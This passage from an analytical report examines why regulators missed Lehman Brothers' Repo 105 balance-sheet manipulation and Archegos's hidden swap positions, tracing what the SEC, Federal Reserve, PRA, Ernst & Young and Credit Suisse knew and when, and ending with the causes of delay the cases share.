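| February 2008 | 49.1 | 15.4 | 17.3 | 1.9 |
| May 2008 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 1.8 |

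These differences were large by Lehman's own standard. When deciding whether to reopen a closed balance sheet, the firm treated any change of 0.1 in net leverage as material.

Lehman had used Repo 105 since 2001, under an internal cap of $22 billion in 2006 and later $25 billion. It went far over the cap from mid-2007, when investors began pressing investment banks to cut their leverage. Lehman could have cut its leverage by selling property and risky loans, but by then it could sell many of these only at a heavy loss. Low prices would also have made investors doubt the values it had put on its other assets. Repo 105 avoided both problems, although the securities Lehman moved were mostly government bonds and others that it could have sold easily.

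Lehman's net leverage did fall between November 2007 and May 2008. The reported figure in the table fell by 4.0 points and the corrected figure by 3.9, so almost all of the improvement was real, at least as measured at the end of each quarter. Repo 105 still made Lehman look safer than it was on every reporting date.

Valukas could find no other use for Repo 105. Lehman could have borrowed the same money more cheaply through ordinary repos. Staff believed that every comparable bank had stopped using such deals, and some of them disliked the deals. In an April 2008 email, Bart McDade called Repo 105 "another drug we r on". He had already proposed a new cap to the executive committee, and after becoming Lehman's president that June, he ordered the firm to cut its use of Repo 105 to $25 billion.

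### Who oversaw Lehman

The SEC supervised Lehman through the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, which the five largest American investment banks had joined voluntarily. They had a strong reason to join, because the European Union intended to regulate global financial firms itself unless an equivalent agency in their home country did. The programme required Lehman's parent company to report regularly to the SEC on its capital and risks, and to maintain controls on those risks.

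Sources disagree about how much power this gave the SEC. Christopher Cox, its chairman until early 2009, told Valukas that its legal authority covered only the subsidiary that traded securities. According to Naked Capitalism's *Lehman* (2010), a blog post on the examiner's findings, the agency had no licence it could threaten to revoke and no statute it could accuse the parent company of breaking. Valukas still thought the SEC was clearly the main regulator. The SEC's rules let it impose extra conditions on a company that broke its undertakings, and in February 2008 Cox himself had told senators that the programme let the agency act quickly on financial weakness. Valukas's argument is stronger, but an official who doubted the agency's powers would still have been slower to use them.

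The New York Fed monitored Lehman as a lender. After Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, the Federal Reserve began offering emergency overnight loans to investment banks like it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010) dates the New York Fed's daily monitoring at the investment banks from 17 March. The monitoring focused on liquidity, the cash a firm can raise quickly. Lehman borrowed from the Fed several times in the following month and then not again until the day it went bankrupt. Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, told Valukas that the New York Fed was a "rather late, reluctant creditor" with no capacity to change how Lehman behaved.

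### Why the officials on site did not find it

Lehman employees who knew about Repo 105 were in regular contact with the agencies. Martin Kelly, who became the firm's global financial controller in December 2007, routinely met officials from the SEC and the New York Fed as part of his job. He told Valukas that he had never mentioned Repo 105 to them. Kelly had doubts about it and warned two successive chief financial officers that it could damage Lehman's reputation if it became public.

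Lehman's published accounts would not have helped the officials either. In them, Lehman described repos as loans and did not mention that it booked tens of billions of dollars of them as sales. Kelly thought that even someone who read the accounts in full would learn nothing about the practice.

Information about Repo 105 was easy to find inside Lehman. From April 2008, a daily report to senior managers, the "Balance Sheet and Disclosure Scorecard", showed how much Repo 105 was reducing the balance sheet. An official who knew about the report could have asked for it. Valukas found no evidence that Lehman had withheld anything an agency requested. He also found no sign that the SEC had asked basic questions about deals that kept assets off the balance sheet. He thought the agency had little excuse, because the energy company Enron had used such deals to mislead investors before it collapsed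 in 2001.

Even if the SEC's monitors had known about Repo 105, they might not have been alarmed. Matthew Eichner, a senior member of the team, told Valukas that they put little weight on leverage figures for complicated firms, and that the Repo 105 totals would not have signalled "that something was terribly wrong". This view of leverage was defensible, because a bank with modest debts and bad assets can be in more danger than one with large debts and safe assets. But Repo 105 also showed that Lehman was willing to arrange its accounts to mislead, which would have given regulators a reason to check its other figures.

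Officials at the New York Fed took Repo 105 more seriously when Valukas described it to them. Geithner said it would have been "a huge issue" at a bank the New York Fed supervised, and one of his examining officers said he would have considered it very important. They said this in 2009, after Lehman had collapsed, when it was easier to be shocked by the practice. In 2008 their staff were tracking whether lenders would keep funding Lehman from one day to the next, and that work did not require them to compare Lehman's balance sheet before and after the end of a quarter.

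A third agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, came closer to finding Repo 105. It oversaw Lehman's savings bank, and its examination report described the firm's repo business but did not mention Repo 105. Its examiner carried out two targeted reviews at Lehman in 2008 but did not know the practice existed. An examiner who saw the contracts would have had trouble spotting it, because Lehman used the same contracts for ordinary repos. The difference was in the accounting entries, which staff made by hand.

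Officials also worried that their questions could do harm. In August 2008 they wanted to know more about Lehman's derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets, in case the firm failed. The FCIC records that a meeting on 15 August "caused a stir in Lehman", and that New York Fed staff had to assure the firm they were not singling it out. An adviser at the Treasury feared that even setting up an industry group to prepare for a large default would signal alarm. The fear was reasonable, because Lehman depended on its lenders' confidence. But it is a weaker excuse for missing Repo 105, because the SEC could have routinely asked every firm in its programme about off-balance-sheet deals years before anyone was nervous.

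The on-site teams had little time to find Repo 105. They arrived after the February 2008 quarter had ended, so they were present for only two quarter-ends before the bankruptcy, in May and August. The SEC had a better chance, since its programme had covered Lehman for several years.

Some commentators doubted that the officials knew so little. RealClearMarkets' *At Lehman, Watchdogs Saw It All* (2010), a column published days after the examiner's findings, argued that the government had either missed the significance of what it saw or approved of it, and that this might give Lehman's executives a defence in court. Naked Capitalism's *SEC, Fed Alerted By Merrill of Lehman Balance Sheet Games* (2010) reported that Merrill Lynch, a rival bank, had warned both agencies in March 2008. The warning gave them good reason to look harder at Lehman's figures, but it does not show that they knew about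 Repo 105. Valukas interviewed at least seven SEC monitors and several New York Fed officials, and all of those he asked said they had not known about it. They had an interest in saying so, but he found no document that contradicted them.

### The warning that reached the auditor

On 16 May 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior vice president who oversaw Lehman's global balance sheet, sent senior managers a letter about possible breaches of the firm's ethics code. The most serious of his six allegations were that Lehman had tens of billions of dollars of balances it could not substantiate, and that it did not value its hard-to-sell assets realistically. He also wrote that the books held about $5 billion more in net assets on the last day of each month than managers were controlling, that the firm had invested too little in its financial systems, and that some of its finance and audit staff were not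 up to their jobs.

The letter did not name Repo 105. Lee raised it in person on 12 June, when two people from Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, interviewed him. Valukas obtained the notes of one of them, Hillary Hansen, which record Lee saying that Lehman had used Repo 105 to move $50 billion off the balance sheet and that the assets had come back days later. William Schlich, the partner in charge of the audit, did not remember Lee mentioning it but accepted that the notes were authentic.

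Schlich and Hansen then spoke to Gerard Reilly, a senior finance executive at Lehman. They said Reilly told them he knew nothing of a $50 billion figure. That is hard to reconcile with an email Reilly sent McDade on 17 June, five days after Lee's interview, with a plan to limit Repo 105 to $25 billion in the next quarter. No notes of the conversation exist, and Reilly died before Valukas could ask him about it.

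Ernst & Young did not pursue the matter. It spoke to the audit committee of Lehman's board on 13 June, the day after the interview, and again on 8 and 22 July, but never mentioned what Lee had said about Repo 105, although the committee's chairman had asked for an investigation of every allegation Lee made. On 10 July it stated in a signed report that it knew of no material changes needed to Lehman's accounts for the quarter.

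Lee, a Lehman employee, had therefore given the firm's outside auditor, Ernst & Young, an accurate figure three months before the bankruptcy. If Ernst & Young had passed it on, the board would have heard it before the SEC did, because the professional standards that Valukas cites called for the auditor to go to Lehman's management, then to the audit committee, and then to consider resigning. The SEC would have learned of Repo 105 promptly only if Lee had gone to it directly, or if its staff had asked to see complaints from employees.

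### What the agencies knew

The SEC had much better information about the risks Lehman was taking. Each day Lehman calculated its "risk appetite", an estimate of how much it could lose and still make a minimal profit, and it set a limit on that figure. Lehman told the SEC that it could not exceed this limit under any circumstances. In May 2007 it agreed to buy a share of Archstone, an apartment company, knowing that the deal would break the limit, and then raised the limit. Lehman was still over the limit for much of the second half of 2007, and at the end of the year it raised the limit again to get back under it.

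SEC staff received monthly figures on whether Lehman was keeping to its own risk limits. In October 2007 they learned that Lehman was more than 20 percent over a limit it had only recently increased. Valukas found that they asked whether the right people at Lehman had been told, and did nothing else. They also let Lehman drop a separate limit on the size of individual deals, which it had exceeded about 30 times by July 2007.

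The SEC also accepted Lehman's stress tests, which estimated the firm's losses in a crisis, even though it knew they left out commercial property, one of the firm's largest risks. The results Lehman sent to the agency never showed a loss as large as $4 billion. In 2008, when Lehman tried including the omitted assets, one scenario produced a loss of $9.4 billion and another $13.4 billion.

The New York Fed ran a tougher test of Lehman's liquidity. On 25 June 2008 it estimated that lenders and trading partners could withdraw $66 billion in a crisis, but Lehman had only $51 billion to pay them. The New York Fed concluded that Lehman should improve its liquidity by $15 billion, according to the FCIC. Neither agency ordered the firm to do so.

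Part of the cash that Lehman claimed to have was not really available. Two banks that processed its trades, Citibank and JPMorgan, had become nervous about it. In June 2008 Lehman deposited $2 billion with Citibank and posted $5 billion of collateral to JPMorgan. It could not use this money elsewhere without disrupting its business, but it continued to count nearly all of it in its reported liquidity of about $40 billion. Valukas describes how the two agencies divided the facts between them:

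| | Citibank deposit, $2 billion | JPMorgan collateral, $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Knew in June that Lehman counted it as liquid | Learned on 12 September that Lehman counted it as liquid |
| New York Fed | Learned in late August that Lehman counted it as liquid | Knew of it by July, and by 20 August that Lehman counted it as liquid |

The entry for the New York Fed and Citibank needs a qualification, because the New York Fed heard about the money in June, about when the SEC did. The FCIC has a message of 19–20 June in which the New York Fed's own monitor at Lehman reported that the firm had agreed to place $2 billion with Citibank "in case of difficulties". A Fed official replied that this did not sound good at all. The New York Fed seems not to have realized until August that Lehman was still telling investors it could spend the money.

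The SEC also had an opportunity to learn more in late August, when its staff heard that JPMorgan wanted $5 billion of collateral from Lehman. Lehman's treasurer told them this would not affect the firm's liquidity. His answer weakens the finding that Lehman withheld nothing an agency asked for, because officials can get an answer to every question and still be misinformed.

The SEC and the Fed signed a memorandum in July 2008 agreeing to share information. Cox and Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, were personally involved in negotiating it, and Valukas blamed their staffs for the failure to carry it out. The New York Fed gave the SEC only what it specifically requested, and the SEC would not hand over its own analyses of Lehman's liquidity because they were still drafts. Fed officials also told Valukas they doubted the SEC's expertise. Bernanke thought it had the mentality of a lawyer enforcing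 rules rather than a banker judging risks.

On 10 September Lehman announced it had about $41 billion of liquidity. Two days later it had less than $2 billion that it could readily turn into cash, and an SEC analyst wrote that nearly all the rest was locked up at the banks that processed its trades. The SEC did not make the firm correct its announcement, though investors could still buy Lehman shares that day.

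The five dates used to compare delays look very different for these dangers:

| Point | Repo 105 | Breached risk limits | Citibank deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1: someone in the firm recognises the danger | March 2008 at the latest | May 2007 | June 2008 |
| t2: senior managers know | March 2008 at the latest | May 2007 | June 2008 |
| t3: the regulator holds a record | No record found before the bankruptcy | October 2007 at the latest | June 2008 |
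| t4: the responsible officials understand | After the bankruptcy | October 2007 | June 2008 at the SEC |
| t5: binding action | None | None | None |

The March 2008 date for Repo 105 is when McDade proposed a cap to the executive committee. Some employees probably saw the danger sooner, so the knowledge lag was at least six months and perhaps much longer. The knowledge lag for the risk limits was about five months, followed by an action lag of at least 11 months. The SEC learned of the Citibank deposit within weeks but took no action in the remaining three months before Lehman failed.

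### Was Repo 105 allowed?

Ernst & Young said in its defence that Lehman had applied the accounting rules correctly. Schlich told Valukas that Ernst & Young had become "comfortable" with Lehman's written policy, and that the deals took assets off the balance sheet because of how the rules worked, not because that was their purpose. He also said the audit did not require Ernst & Young to check how many deals Lehman did or when. In 2007 Lehman had given Ernst & Young a document showing about $29 billion of Repo 105 deals at the end of that February, so the auditor knew the deals were large even before it spoke to Lee.

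Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with SFAS 140. He argued that it made no difference, because US courts have held that accounts can follow every specific rule and still mislead investors overall. This seems right, because even if the rules let Lehman treat the deals as sales, they did not require it to hide that it would have to reverse $50 billion of them within days, or to describe its repos as loans.

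One Lehman manager, Kaushik Amin, offered a different defence. He thought the deals were irrelevant to investors because the securities were easy to sell, so moving them did not disguise the firm's real risks. His view has some support, since Moody's, one of the three main credit rating agencies, and the SEC's monitors gave Lehman's net leverage little weight. But analysts at the other two agencies, Fitch and Standard & Poor's, said it would have made no difference to them that the securities were easy to sell. The Fitch analyst said the practice "sounded like fraud". Lehman had also used its lower leverage to argue against a downgrade, so it evidently expected the rating agencies to care.

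Several of Lehman's most senior executives said they knew about Repo 105 in general but not how much the firm used it. Valukas left it to a court to decide whether to believe them, but noted that many of them had regularly received documents giving the totals. McDade at first denied knowing that the amount had ever exceeded $20 billion, then acknowledged in a second interview that he had known.

Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to bring claims against chief executive Richard Fuld, three former chief financial officers and Ernst & Young. Those claims never went to trial. Ernst & Young paid $99 million in 2013 to settle with Lehman's investors, and $10 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, without admitting wrongdoing. Neither the SEC nor federal prosecutors brought charges against Lehman's executives over Repo 105.

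### Could the regulators have saved Lehman?

Knowing about Repo 105 would probably not have made the SEC act. It had known for months that Lehman was ignoring its risk limits and overstating its liquidity, and had acted on neither. Eichner's remark about leverage suggests it would have treated Repo 105 the same way. At the Fed, vice chairman Donald Kohn wrote to Bernanke on 13 June 2008 that the question was when and how Lehman would go out of business, "not whether".

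Forcing Lehman to publish its true figures that summer could also have frightened its lenders, brought the collapse forward and endangered the financial system. Officials who kept quiet avoided that risk but put investors' money at risk.

Valukas told Congress that no single action would clearly have prevented Lehman's failure, and that even the most engaged regulator might not have saved the firm. But he thought acting sooner would have improved the chances of a less abrupt collapse, and gave the Citibank deposit as an example. In June, when the deposit was the only hole in Lehman's reported liquidity, the firm could have disclosed it without much damage. After that, Lehman could hardly have counted as liquid the much larger sums it pledged to its banks over the summer.

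## Why did no regulator see the size of Archegos's positions before it collapsed?

Archegos bet on share prices through private contracts with at least seven banks, and in the United States nobody had to report those contracts to a regulator. Each bank could see only its own part of the total. Banks in Europe did have to report such contracts, so records of some of Archegos's positions were in official databases for months before it defaulted on 26 March 2021. There is no sign that any official combined these records in time.

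Credit Suisse's risk staff, however, could see that the bank's own dealings with Archegos were dangerous, and some had been saying so since the summer of 2020. The bank did not demand enough collateral, and nothing in the published findings suggests that it alerted its regulators.

### How Archegos bet on shares it did not own

Archegos began as a hedge fund called Tiger Asia. In 2012 the fund pleaded guilty to wire fraud and settled insider-trading allegations with the SEC. Its founder, Bill Hwang, then returned outside investors' money and turned the firm into a family office, a company that manages one family's wealth. The family office started with roughly $500 million, according to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), written by Paul, Weiss.

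Archegos traded through prime brokers, as hedge funds do. Prime brokers are banks that finance and service their clients' trading. A client with $20 that wants to buy $100 of a company's shares can borrow the other $80 from its prime broker. The client then owns the shares, and the bank holds them as security for the loan.

A total return swap gives the client the same gains and losses as owning the shares. The client deposits $20 with the bank as margin, which is collateral against the bank's losses. If $100 of shares rises to $110, the bank pays the client $10. If it falls to $90, the client pays the bank $10. The client also pays interest. The bank usually buys $100 of the shares itself, so its gains on them cover what it owes the client. All payments are in cash, and the client never owns the shares.

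If the client stops paying, the bank must sell shares it no longer has a reason to hold, and it bears the loss if the price has dropped by the time it finds buyers. The deposit made at the start, called initial margin, is meant to cover this loss. It is separate from variation margin, the daily payments that pass gains and losses between the two sides.

At Credit Suisse, the initial margin on Archegos's swaps was a fixed sum of dollars, set when each swap began and unchanged for its life, typically two years. Suppose a client posts $7.50 on a $100 position and the shares double:

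| | At the start | After the shares double |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the position | $100 | $200 |
| Fixed initial margin | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Fixed margin as a share of the position | 7.5% | 3.75% |
| Margin needed to stay at 7.5% | $7.50 | $15 |

The client has made $100 and can withdraw it as variation margin, which leaves the bank with $7.50 to protect a $200 position. If the client then defaults and the shares drop 20 percent before the bank can sell them, the bank has $7.50 to cover a $40 loss.

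Credit Suisse avoided this problem on its share loans through dynamic margining. It recalculated the margin as prices moved, and charged more if a client's portfolio was hard to sell or concentrated in a few shares. Its systems could not do the same for American clients' swaps until September 2020. That month its technology staff proposed a simpler fix, estimated to cost $150,000, that would have adjusted the margin as the share price changed. The bank had not funded it by the time Archegos defaulted.

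Archegos's own buying helped it build larger positions. When it took out a new swap, a bank bought the shares, which tended to push up the price. The rise produced variation margin that Archegos could withdraw and post as initial margin on more swaps. At an initial margin rate of 7.5 percent, each dollar it withdrew could support more than $13 of new positions. *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a paper by economists at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Union's markets regulator, tracks one unnamed stock whose price rose 80 percent in about six weeks while Archegos's position in it quadrupled. The paper says Archegos probably caused the rise.

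### Why US disclosure rules did not catch it

An investor that owns more than 5 percent of an American company's shares must disclose it publicly. Archegos's swaps did not count towards the 5 percent because its banks owned the shares. The banks disclosed these holdings under their own names, and their filings did not show that one client was behind them. Journalists later estimated from the filings, as ESMA notes, that at the end of 2020 the banks' holdings linked to Archegos came to more than 20 percent of the shares of three companies and more than 40 percent of those of a fourth. The SEC later alleged that by the end of March 2021 Archegos had an interest in more than half the shares of five companies.

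Hedge fund managers also send the SEC confidential reports on their operations and strategies. Family offices are exempt because they do not manage outsiders' money. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to protect investors, but a family office that borrows like a hedge fund can harm its banks just as much. The exemption also covers a lot of money. ESMA quotes an estimate that family offices had about $5.9 trillion in assets at the end of 2019.

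Reports on the swaps themselves could have filled the gap, but the US rules requiring firms to report swaps on single shares took effect only on 8 November 2021, more than seven months after the default.

Credit Suisse employees understood that Archegos liked swaps for their "anonymity". Swaps also appealed to Archegos because they required less margin. A US industry rule required a margin of at least 15 percent on Archegos's share loans, but Credit Suisse applied no such minimum to its swaps.

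None of this secrecy was illegal in itself. In May 2025, appeal judges in New York heard a case accusing Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs of selling shares on inside information as Archegos collapsed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Get Receptive Judges in Archegos Appeal* (2025), the judges were uncomfortable that Archegos had built such large positions so quietly, but pointed out that the SEC allows these swaps.

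### What Credit Suisse did with its own warnings

In May 2019 Archegos asked Credit Suisse to lower the margin on its swaps, which then averaged about 20 percent, and said that another prime broker offered better terms. Most of the swaps were short positions, which gain when prices fall, so they partly offset the shares Archegos held through the bank. The bank calculated that its total margin would still be almost three times its exposure in a severe crash, and agreed to 7.5 percent. In return Archegos accepted, by email, that the rate would rise on any position larger than two days' average trading in the share. Archegos regularly exceeded this threshold, but the bank never charged the higher rate.

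Early in 2020 Archegos shifted its portfolio toward long positions. By September about three-quarters of its $9.5 billion of positions at the bank were long, and the average margin on its swaps had dropped to 5.9 percent. The bank had given Archegos a discount on margin because its long and short positions offset each other, but Archegos kept the discount after they no longer did.

Credit Suisse had two main ways of measuring the danger. Potential exposure was an estimate of the most it could lose if a client defaulted, leaving out the worst 5 percent of outcomes. Scenario exposure was the loss, after margin, in a sudden market crash. Archegos broke both limits repeatedly:

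| Date | Measure | Amount | Limit | What the bank did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2020 | Potential exposure | $203 million | $20 million | Left the margin unchanged |
| 22 July 2020 | Scenario exposure | $828 million | $250 million | Discussed new margin rules but never introduced them |
| 24 August 2020 | Potential exposure | $528 million | $20 million | Switched to a milder crash scenario |
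| 17 February 2021 | Potential exposure | $550 million | $50 million | Obtained $500 million of initial margin |

The original scenario assumed a 30 percent fall in developed-market share prices, and the milder one assumed 20 percent. Even so, Archegos was at nearly twice its limit on 1 September. In early 2021 the bank lowered its internal credit rating for Archegos but raised the ceiling on potential exposure from $20 million to $50 million, much as Lehman had raised its own limits. The bank's guidelines suggested no more than $10 million for a client with the new rating.

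Staff had some reason to distrust the potential exposure figures. The bank had changed how it calculated them in January 2020, and some of the large figures that followed turned out to be errors. The measure could also be far too low. After the bank obtained the extra margin in February 2021, Archegos's potential exposure fell to about $220,000 on 5 March, three weeks before the default. But these flaws do not excuse the bank's inaction, because the crash scenarios were a separate warning, and Archegos had been over the scenario limit almost every week since July.

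The stronger reason was the bank's fear of losing the client. When the head of the risk unit inside its prime brokerage business died in February 2020, the bank gave the job to a sales manager who had handled the Archegos account. A year later, the separate credit risk department wanted Archegos to post about $1 billion more in collateral. The new head of the unit objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and got $500 million, nearly all of it money that Archegos already had on deposit there and could have withdrawn. The bank had earned about $16 million in revenue from Archegos in 2020, and it lost $5.5 billion when Archegos collapsed.

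In September 2020 a credit analyst wrote to his supervisor that everyone he would trust "to have a backbone" had left the in-house risk unit. The supervisor agreed that the unit was not doing enough about Archegos. They asked the unit again for progress, and it replied that progress was being made.

### Two committee meetings and a margin call

Credit Suisse had a smaller loss of the same kind in March 2020, when another hedge fund, Malachite, defaulted and cost it $214 million. In response, the bank set up a committee of senior managers to review risky clients. At its first meeting, on 29 September 2020, the committee discussed Archegos. It asked the credit risk department to report any changes and decided to discuss the client again at a later meeting. It set no deadline. One member later told the investigators that the committee had no "teeth".

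The committee next discussed Archegos on 8 March 2021. By then Archegos had about $20 billion of swap positions at the bank, compared with $5 billion for the next largest client. The committee wanted Archegos on dynamic margining within a couple of weeks, and wanted the bank to ask for another $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week. Software staff had calculated in February that applying the bank's existing rules for Archegos's share loans to its swaps would require an extra $3 billion. The head of the risk unit had received that figure, but the Credit Suisse investigators found no evidence that he passed it on to the credit risk department.

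Archegos put off talks about the new margin rules and started withdrawing money. The bank paid it $2.4 billion between 11 and 19 March in gains on its swaps, which it had a contractual right to collect. Analysts in both risk departments approved every payment. But the contract let the bank demand more initial margin on three days' notice, and the investigators found no sign that anyone considered doing so. On 12 March the bank renewed more than $13 billion of swaps for two years, apparently by mistake. The renewal did not add to the loss, because the old swaps would have run until after the default.

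On 22 March the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, announced that it would sell new shares, and its share price began to fall. Two days later another large holding, Tencent Music Entertainment, fell about 20 percent. That evening Credit Suisse told Archegos to expect a margin call of more than $2.5 billion the next day, and Archegos replied that it could not pay. The chief executive of Credit Suisse's investment bank and the group's chief risk officer heard about the situation the same evening, and neither could recall having heard of Archegos before.

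On the evening of 25 March, Archegos held a call with its prime brokers and told them it had $120 billion of gross exposure (its long and short positions added together) and only $9 billion to $10 billion of equity left. It asked them not to declare a default while it sold its positions gradually, but they refused, and Credit Suisse sent its default notice the next morning.

The banks then sold the same few shares as prices fell, and those that sold slowly tended to lose the most. ESMA put the banks' combined losses at more than $10 billion, including $2.9 billion at Nomura and about $0.9 billion each at UBS and Morgan Stanley.

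### What Archegos lied about

In July 2024, a Manhattan jury convicted Hwang of wire fraud, securities fraud and market manipulation. Prosecutors had accused him of lying to banks about Archegos's portfolio so that he could borrow more. His lawyer told the jury that the trading had been disastrous but legal, according to the case summaries in Law360's *USA v. HWANG*.

The investigators for Credit Suisse's board also thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank about the full extent of its positions. Archegos would not answer specific questions about what it held elsewhere. On 19 February 2021 it told the credit risk department that it had $6.6 billion in cash and spare margin and had cut its borrowing. This reassured the staff, who were then pressing for more collateral.

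But Archegos had also told the bank a good deal that should have worried it. By April 2020, the bank knew that its own share of the portfolio was representative of the rest, and it knew the names of six other prime brokers Archegos used. In December, Archegos reported that its five largest long positions were worth 175 percent of its net assets. Its estimate of how long it would take to sell everything had risen from a few days to between two weeks and a month. In October, it had even mentioned that Credit Suisse was its only prime broker not adjusting the margin on its swaps.

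By February 2021 an analyst in the in-house risk unit had warned his boss that this meant all the brokers would be trying to sell the same shares at once if there was trouble. He added that they could cause the collapse themselves if they all raised their margin requirements together. His boss answered only the part about collecting more margin, and later told the investigators that he had not focused on the rest.

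Archegos's secrecy and lies help explain why no bank knew the total, but they do much less to explain why Credit Suisse held so little margin against positions on its own books. The bank could also have roughly estimated the total. It had about $20 billion of positions in its own accounts, and at least six other banks had similar ones, so the total was bound to be many times what Archegos could afford to lose.

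A judge sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison in November 2024, and Archegos's former chief financial officer received eight years in January 2025. Hwang appealed. In December 2025 he also asked the court to cancel the order that he compensate the banks, because the judge's clerk had accepted a job at a law firm that represents Morgan Stanley. He has also applied for a presidential pardon (Basil, 2026, *Archegos' Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud*). In January 2026 he was free on bail while his appeal continued (Burton, Natarajan and Eom, *Archegos founder Bill Hwang seeks pardon for fraud that cost banks US$10b*).

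### What each regulator could see

The regulator closest to the swaps was the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It oversaw Credit Suisse's London subsidiaries. The bank's staff in New York negotiated and monitored Archegos's trades but recorded them in those subsidiaries' accounts, a practice known as remote booking. By March 2021 one of those subsidiaries had $23 billion of Archegos's positions and the bank's American subsidiary had $600 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023).

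The PRA had already written to the bank in 2019 that remote booking and risk management were problems. In 2020 it wrote again that the bank had made progress but still had significant work to do. The PRA therefore knew about a general weakness that turned out to matter, though there is no indication that it knew about Archegos. Because it only sent letters, the case also counts as an action lag of more than a year.

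The investigators disagreed about how much remote booking mattered. Paul, Weiss concluded that remote booking did not appear to have prevented the bank from identifying the risk. The PRA thought it had left London with inadequate oversight, and noted that some senior people there did not know about the client until 24 March. Both can be right, because staff in New York identified the danger, but the colleagues in London who might have challenged them were too far from the client to press hard.

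The Federal Reserve oversaw Credit Suisse's American operations. When it announced a penalty in July 2023, the Federal Reserve Board (2023) said that the bank had failed to manage the risk from Archegos "despite repeated warnings". The warnings were red flags that the bank's own staff, not the Fed, had raised with several levels of management, according to the wording of the order quoted in Investment Executive's *UBS sanctioned for Credit Suisse’s Archegos failures*. The Fed also mentioned "longstanding deficiencies" in other risk programmes, but did not say when its supervisors had first noticed them.

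The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) supervised the group as a whole. It would normally learn about a client from the group's senior managers, but the chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos until two days before the default. More junior staff could still have told a regulator. Enforcement notices are a poor guide to what the regulator knew, because their purpose is to set out what the firm did wrong.

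The PRA found that Credit Suisse had broken rules on care, prudence, risk management and organisation. It did not accuse the bank of breaking its rule that firms must be open with it and tell it anything it would reasonably expect to know. This suggests that the bank mishandled the danger without setting out to conceal it from supervisors.

The SEC knew of Hwang from the 2012 insider-trading case, but it received no reports on the swaps and none of the reports that a hedge fund would have filed. It had only the banks' disclosures of shares they owned. A separate agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), regulates swaps on broad market indices under US law. Archegos used index positions mostly as short hedges, so the CFTC's records could have shown at most the part of the portfolio that did not cause the collapse.

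### The European records

The European Market Infrastructure Regulation requires banks in the EU to report all their derivatives, including swaps on single shares and trades with family offices, to central databases that regulators can search. After Archegos defaulted, ESMA's economists searched for it and found hundreds of trades with eight firms belonging to six banking groups.

Archegos's reported positions grew by about 180 percent during 2020. Most were with banks in Britain, which stopped reporting to the EU's databases at the end of that year, after Britain left the EU, so the EU's records lost those positions just before the final surge. The positions that remained grew by about 365 percent between mid-January and mid-March 2021. On 26 February, five stocks made up 80 percent of the long positions. A week before the default, the trades in the EU's records for one stock amounted to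 almost twice that stock's average daily trading.

ESMA found that there were warning signs two months before the collapse, which is hard to reconcile with its description of Archegos's operations as largely invisible to regulators. The records were partial, but an official who had searched for them would have seen a very large and concentrated portfolio growing extraordinarily fast.

ESMA's economists knew to look for Archegos, whereas an official in early 2021 would have had to pick it out from everyone else who used swaps. A method described in the Bank of England's *Shining a light on hidden leverage* partly solves this problem. Analysts plot each client's swap positions against their growth over three months, pick out those that are both large and growing fast, and then check how many banks each client is using. Archegos would probably have stood out, at least in the British data. But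 that is easier to say in hindsight, because the method was designed with knowledge of Archegos.

The five dates used for Boeing and Lehman can be applied to Credit Suisse's exposure as follows:

| Point | For Credit Suisse's exposure to Archegos |
|---|---|
| t1: someone in the firm recognises the danger | April 2020 at the earliest; clearly by September 2020 |
| t2: senior managers know | September 2020 in the investment bank; 24 March 2021 for the group's chief risk officer |
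| t3: the regulator holds a record | 2020, but only in European swap reports |
| t4: the responsible officials understand | No evidence of any date before the default |
| t5: binding action | July 2023 |

The knowledge lag was at least six months, or about 11 months if counted from the first large breach in April 2020. The action lag of more than two years matters less, because it began after the loss. The total size of Archegos's positions does not fit the table, because only people at Archegos knew it and the firm had no supervisor to tell.

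### Penalties and new rules

UBS took over Credit Suisse in June 2023, before regulators imposed penalties over Archegos, so UBS paid them. The Federal Reserve fined it $268.5 million. The PRA reduced its penalty from £124 million to £87 million because Credit Suisse's subsidiaries settled early. FINMA ended its proceedings the same month as these fines and, like the Fed, ordered improvements in risk management, according to FX News Group's *UBS resolves Credit Suisse regulatory matters related to Archegos*. The Fed ended its enforcement action in May 2026, according to RegAlert's *Federal Reserve Board Terminates Enforcement Actions with UBS and Credit Suisse Entities* (2026).

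The bank acted before it was fined. Between September 2020 and the default, it had moved only four clients to dynamic margining of their swaps. In the 90 days after the default, it moved 195. The technology had therefore been usable for months, but the bank had been unwilling to impose it on clients.

Regulators have closed some of the gaps. International standards now require initial margin on swaps like these, normally 15 percent for shares under the standard method, which is twice what Credit Suisse charged. The requirement began to apply to clients with more than $50 billion of such contracts in September 2021, about six months after Archegos collapsed. A client posting 15 percent can still hold positions worth more than six times the money it posts. The SEC also proposed that large hedge fund advisers report extraordinary losses within one business day, but the proposal would not have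 applied to family offices like Archegos.

The reports that began in November 2021 give the SEC new information about single-stock swaps, but they do not help the banks, which still cannot see a client's positions with their competitors. This was one reason risk officers doubted that regulators' data would prevent a repeat, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time*. ESMA similarly said that even a bank that requires extra margin for concentrated positions may require too little if it doesn't know that other banks hold the same ones.

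In December 2021 the SEC proposed making investors publicly disclose any very large position in single-stock swaps. Under such a rule, each of Archegos's banks could have seen roughly how much the others were financing. Disclosure would also let competitors copy an investor's positions or trade against them. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so a prime broker that wants to know what a client holds elsewhere still mostly has to ask the client.

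## Which causes of delay do the three cases share?

All three cases share two causes of delay. People in different organisations or departments each knew part of what mattered, and the danger grew after somebody had accepted a smaller version of it. The evidence of deception is strong only for Archegos, which lied to its banks.

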